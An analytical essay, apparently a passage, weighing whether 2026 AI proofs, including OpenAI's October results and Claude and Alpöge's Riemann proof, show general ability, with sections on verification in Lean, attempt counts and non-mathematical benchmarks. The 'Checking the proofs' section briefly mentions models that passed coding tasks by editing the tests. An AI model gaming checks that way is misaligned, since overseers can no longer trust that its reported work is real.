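The number of primes below $x$ can then differ from its predicted value by at most about $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis reduces this limit to about $\sqrt{x}$. When $x$ is $10^{24}$, the largest possible error falls from about $10^{21}$ to about $10^{12}$. Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the full hypothesis six weeks after OpenAI's result.

The Riemann hypothesis has another advantage as evidence, because people had named it in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepts that people could reasonably ask whether earlier systems were solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. But he says the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people most often named beforehand as a warning sign. A developer has much less opportunity to pick a task that suits its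 system when outsiders chose the task decades ago.

The proof surprised nearly everyone, but surprise alone doesn't show that a system is general. Yudkowsky notes that a week earlier forecasters had expected the proof in 2035, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

Suppose an observer thought the best AI system had a 1 percent chance of finding a particular proof in 2026 and a 10 percent chance of being general. If a general system had a 2 percent chance of finding the proof and any other system had a 0.9 percent chance, the proof would raise the observer's estimate that the system is general to about 20 percent. If those chances were 9 percent and 0.1 percent, the proof would raise the estimate to about 90 percent, even though the observer would be equally surprised by it.

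People can overreact to a mathematical result even when using it only to predict other mathematics. Mowshowitz describes a prediction market on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The market's probability that someone would settle the question before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week. If the Riemann proof was the only reason, traders were giving it a likelihood ratio of at least 19. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks the original 5 percent was too low.

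### How the systems found the proofs

According to The Decoder, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to develop its Olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning system. Critics complained that the company had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs, and questioned how far the result would carry over to other fields.

OpenAI disclosed more in October 2026, though still not how it had trained the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI says the computing used averaged roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI can't have used the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before.

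This makes brute search a less likely explanation for most of the results, and it means experts didn't have to guide the model through each proof. The zeta-function result is an exception, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

The Riemann proof involved much more human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and made tens of astonishing suggestions.

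The proof needed a chain of theta lifts, which transfer information between different kinds of mathematical object. One of Claude's suggestions was how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

So the November proof is evidence of what Claude and a specialist can do together, while most of the October results are evidence of what a model can do nearly alone. A marketing manager who asked Claude to plan a product launch might have nobody to guide Claude as Alpöge did.

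Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write letters and computer programs. OpenAI calls its October system an "internal frontier model", but readers can infer little from that term about how much of the training was mathematical. A model can accept questions on any subject even if its best results come from heavy training in one.

### Checking the proofs

The systems can't have produced these results from memory, because nobody had published solutions. The remaining worry is that a system might satisfy a checker without proving the right theorem, just as some models passed coding tasks by editing the tests.

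Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers checked it within about a day:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
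2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The volunteers ran the last of these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. A shortcut is very unlikely to have passed all these checks.

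The October results were checked less thoroughly at first. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) says about a third did. As of 10 October, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

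Some results also depend on others in the same release. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relied on two other new results that nobody had yet confirmed. If either supporting proof had failed, the proof of this answer would have failed too.

A correct formal proof can mislead readers about how a model reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. A computer check of the Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but the written argument may not show how the model solved the problem.

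Translating proofs into Lean is also a substantial programming task, and AI became much better at it during 2026. According to *Transformation*, Meta's attempt in May to translate 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same work in 30 hours. These results are evidence of capability in large programming projects as well as mathematics, but only in projects where a computer can check each step.

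### How many attempts

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems and got 372 results. Of those results, 63 percent were full solutions and 27 percent solved special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which a program can't find by trying one example after another.

These figures imply 234 full solutions. A system that couldn't do research mathematics might get one or two by luck, but not that many, so the results are overwhelming evidence of mathematical ability.

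The release is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because all the problems draw on mathematical skill. Suppose $k$ tasks have the same loading on the general factor, and the unexplained parts of their scores all correlate at $\rho$. Together they provide as much evidence about the general factor as this many independent tasks:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 372 results count as about two independent tasks. Another thousand theorems would hardly change that number, but one good result in an unrelated field would raise it to about three.

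The Riemann proof has no equivalent count, but Anthropic reports one earlier failure. In August 2026 it announced a smaller result about the zeta function, which Claude had found after someone asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't do that, but it wrote up what it had found and recommended that a human number theorist check the result.

A fuller record would also include other problems on which an expert and Claude spent months without success. A user starting a new problem of similar difficulty should expect a long and probably fruitless project if there were nineteen such failures, but could be much more optimistic if there were only one.

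### New concepts or new combinations

Tao suggested a reason why solving the Riemann hypothesis might reveal more than solving other problems. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, he said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas.

Connecting known methods from a huge literature is quite different from inventing concepts. A system that connects known methods could be very useful in law or medicine, where most problems have relevant precedents. A system that invents concepts should also be able to make progress where nobody has written down anything useful.

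So far, the proofs seem mainly to connect existing mathematics. The paper on OpenAI's zeta-function result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which settled an analogous problem about a different kind of number system. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the new argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

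But the proof may still contain new concepts. Alpöge calls one of its two starting ideas "new and shocking". He released only code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years. Until mathematicians extract them, the proof is stronger evidence of an ability to combine known methods than of an ability to invent new ones.

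Treating the invention of new concepts as the real test of general intelligence is also a problem. Most professionals never invent one, yet they can adapt to a new client, notice that a request makes no sense and ask for missing information. A system could invent a new branch of mathematics and still be poor at all three.

### Results outside mathematics

We can also look directly at how AI systems performed on other work during the same period. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

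This is a very large improvement on varied, practical work, so it is hard to argue that AI progressed only in mathematics. However, the best public model still fell short of a professional on most of the projects. By this index, the observer's claim is false for that model, and we can judge this without any mathematical result.

TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, shows much less progress. It measures how often a model matches experts' labels when choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while the researchers estimated that people would match them on 77 percent. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

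With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of runs. The test is too small to show that the newer models are worse than the August one, or that any of them is worse than guessing, but it can show that models near 50 percent are well below 77 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as high as the best model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so its result on this test is a reason for caution about inferring research judgement from a high general score.

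TASTE covers one narrow kind of judgement, and its expert labels may reflect preferences that other experts don't share, so it doesn't show that AI models have poor judgement in general. The Remote Labor Index is limited as a comparison with mathematics because developers may have trained their models for freelance-style work as well. Both abilities could then have improved at the same time without either helping the other.

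The proofs and the scores above also come from different systems. OpenAI's proofs in May and October came from internal models, while the scores are for publicly available models. The October model might complete far more than 41 percent of the freelance projects, or do worse than public models that developers have trained to work for customers. A fair test would give the same system both the theorems and the projects.

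### The argument about what the results show

OpenAI treats progress in mathematics as a step towards wider uses. When it released the October results, it said testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for advancing those fields. Mathematics is a practical place to start because the problems are difficult, the answers are clear, and a method that improves long chains of reasoning could be useful in physics or engineering. But as with AlphaGo, a general method doesn't guarantee that the finished system is general.

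In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that readers have "zero idea" how far the result generalises outside mathematics, because the October announcement didn't explain the procedure, the architecture or the training. In his view, the system could be a legitimate step towards general AI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality.

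One of his complaints was that the failure rate was unknown, but OpenAI did say how many problems were attempted. His main objection is harder to answer, because the same 372 results could come from reasoning that also works in business or from training that works only when a computer can check the answer, and the proofs alone can't show which.

Yudkowsky is far more alarmed than Marcus. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself, but his prediction could be right even if the same system remained bad at running a meeting. Williams similarly considers a world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

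In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. If they are right, we could prove that a system is general and still not know how soon it will change the way companies work.

METR, which tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This improvement may not narrow the gap between success rates on those tasks and on tasks that a computer can check. For example, if success rises from 40 to 90 percent on checkable tasks and from 20 to 45 percent on hard-to-score tasks, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 45.

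Mathematics also provides some evidence about work that no program can check. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had contacted Vakil about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. The draft was in ordinary mathematical language, so finding the problems required more than running Lean. The task still differs from judging a wedding plan, whose quality depends on the couple, because an error in a proof is an error for every reader.

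### Putting the evidence together

The table below applies each step of the assessment to the claim that the systems could do most open-ended professional work.

| Step | Finding | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The Olympiad problems were too easy or too hard to be informative, but the 2026 problems were far beyond earlier systems | Almost none for 2025, upward for 2026 |
| Method | Most October results needed one prompt, while the Riemann proof needed an expert | Upward, more for October |
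| Shortcuts | Nobody had published answers, and the Riemann proof passed independent checks | Little need to discount the results |
| Reporting | OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, but the Riemann proof has no similar record | Strongly upward for mathematics, slightly for other work |
| Loading | Scores on ordinary mathematics benchmarks track other text benchmarks, but a first proof has no reliable loading | Slightly upward |
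| Transfer | In experiments, gains from mathematics training were smaller and less reliable on distant tasks | Little change for distant tasks |
| Breadth | Public models improved greatly on freelance projects but not on TASTE | Upward for freelance work, downward for research judgement |

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, the observer must specify an alternative to a general system. One alternative, based on Marcus's suggestion, is a *checkable-task specialist*, which is excellent whenever a computer can check the answer and unremarkable otherwise. Other non-general systems lack that ability and would have perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing the October results.

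Suppose a general system and a checkable-task specialist would each produce them with probability 0.6, and half of all plausible non-general systems are such specialists. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 2.0$$

and a 10 percent estimate that the system is general rises to 18 percent. These numbers are guesses, so the next table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

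| Unknown | Range | Likelihood ratio | A 10 percent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a general system produces the results | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 10% to 23% |
| Chance that a checkable-task specialist produces them | 0.8 to 0.3 | 1.5 to 3.9 | 14% to 30% |
| Share of non-general systems that are checkable-task specialists | 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.1 to 8.7 | 11% to 49% |
| Chance that undisclosed help would produce them with any system | 0.1 to 0 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 16% to 18% |

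How much someone should change their estimate after the October results depends mostly on how common they think checkable-task specialists are. If they think developers can easily train a system to excel at checkable tasks alone, they should barely change it. If they think such systems are rare, because reasoning this good nearly always carries over to other work, they should raise it to almost half.

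More theorems won't settle that disagreement, since both kinds of system would produce them. OpenAI could do much more to settle it by running the October model on the Remote Labor Index and TASTE, and publishing both scores.
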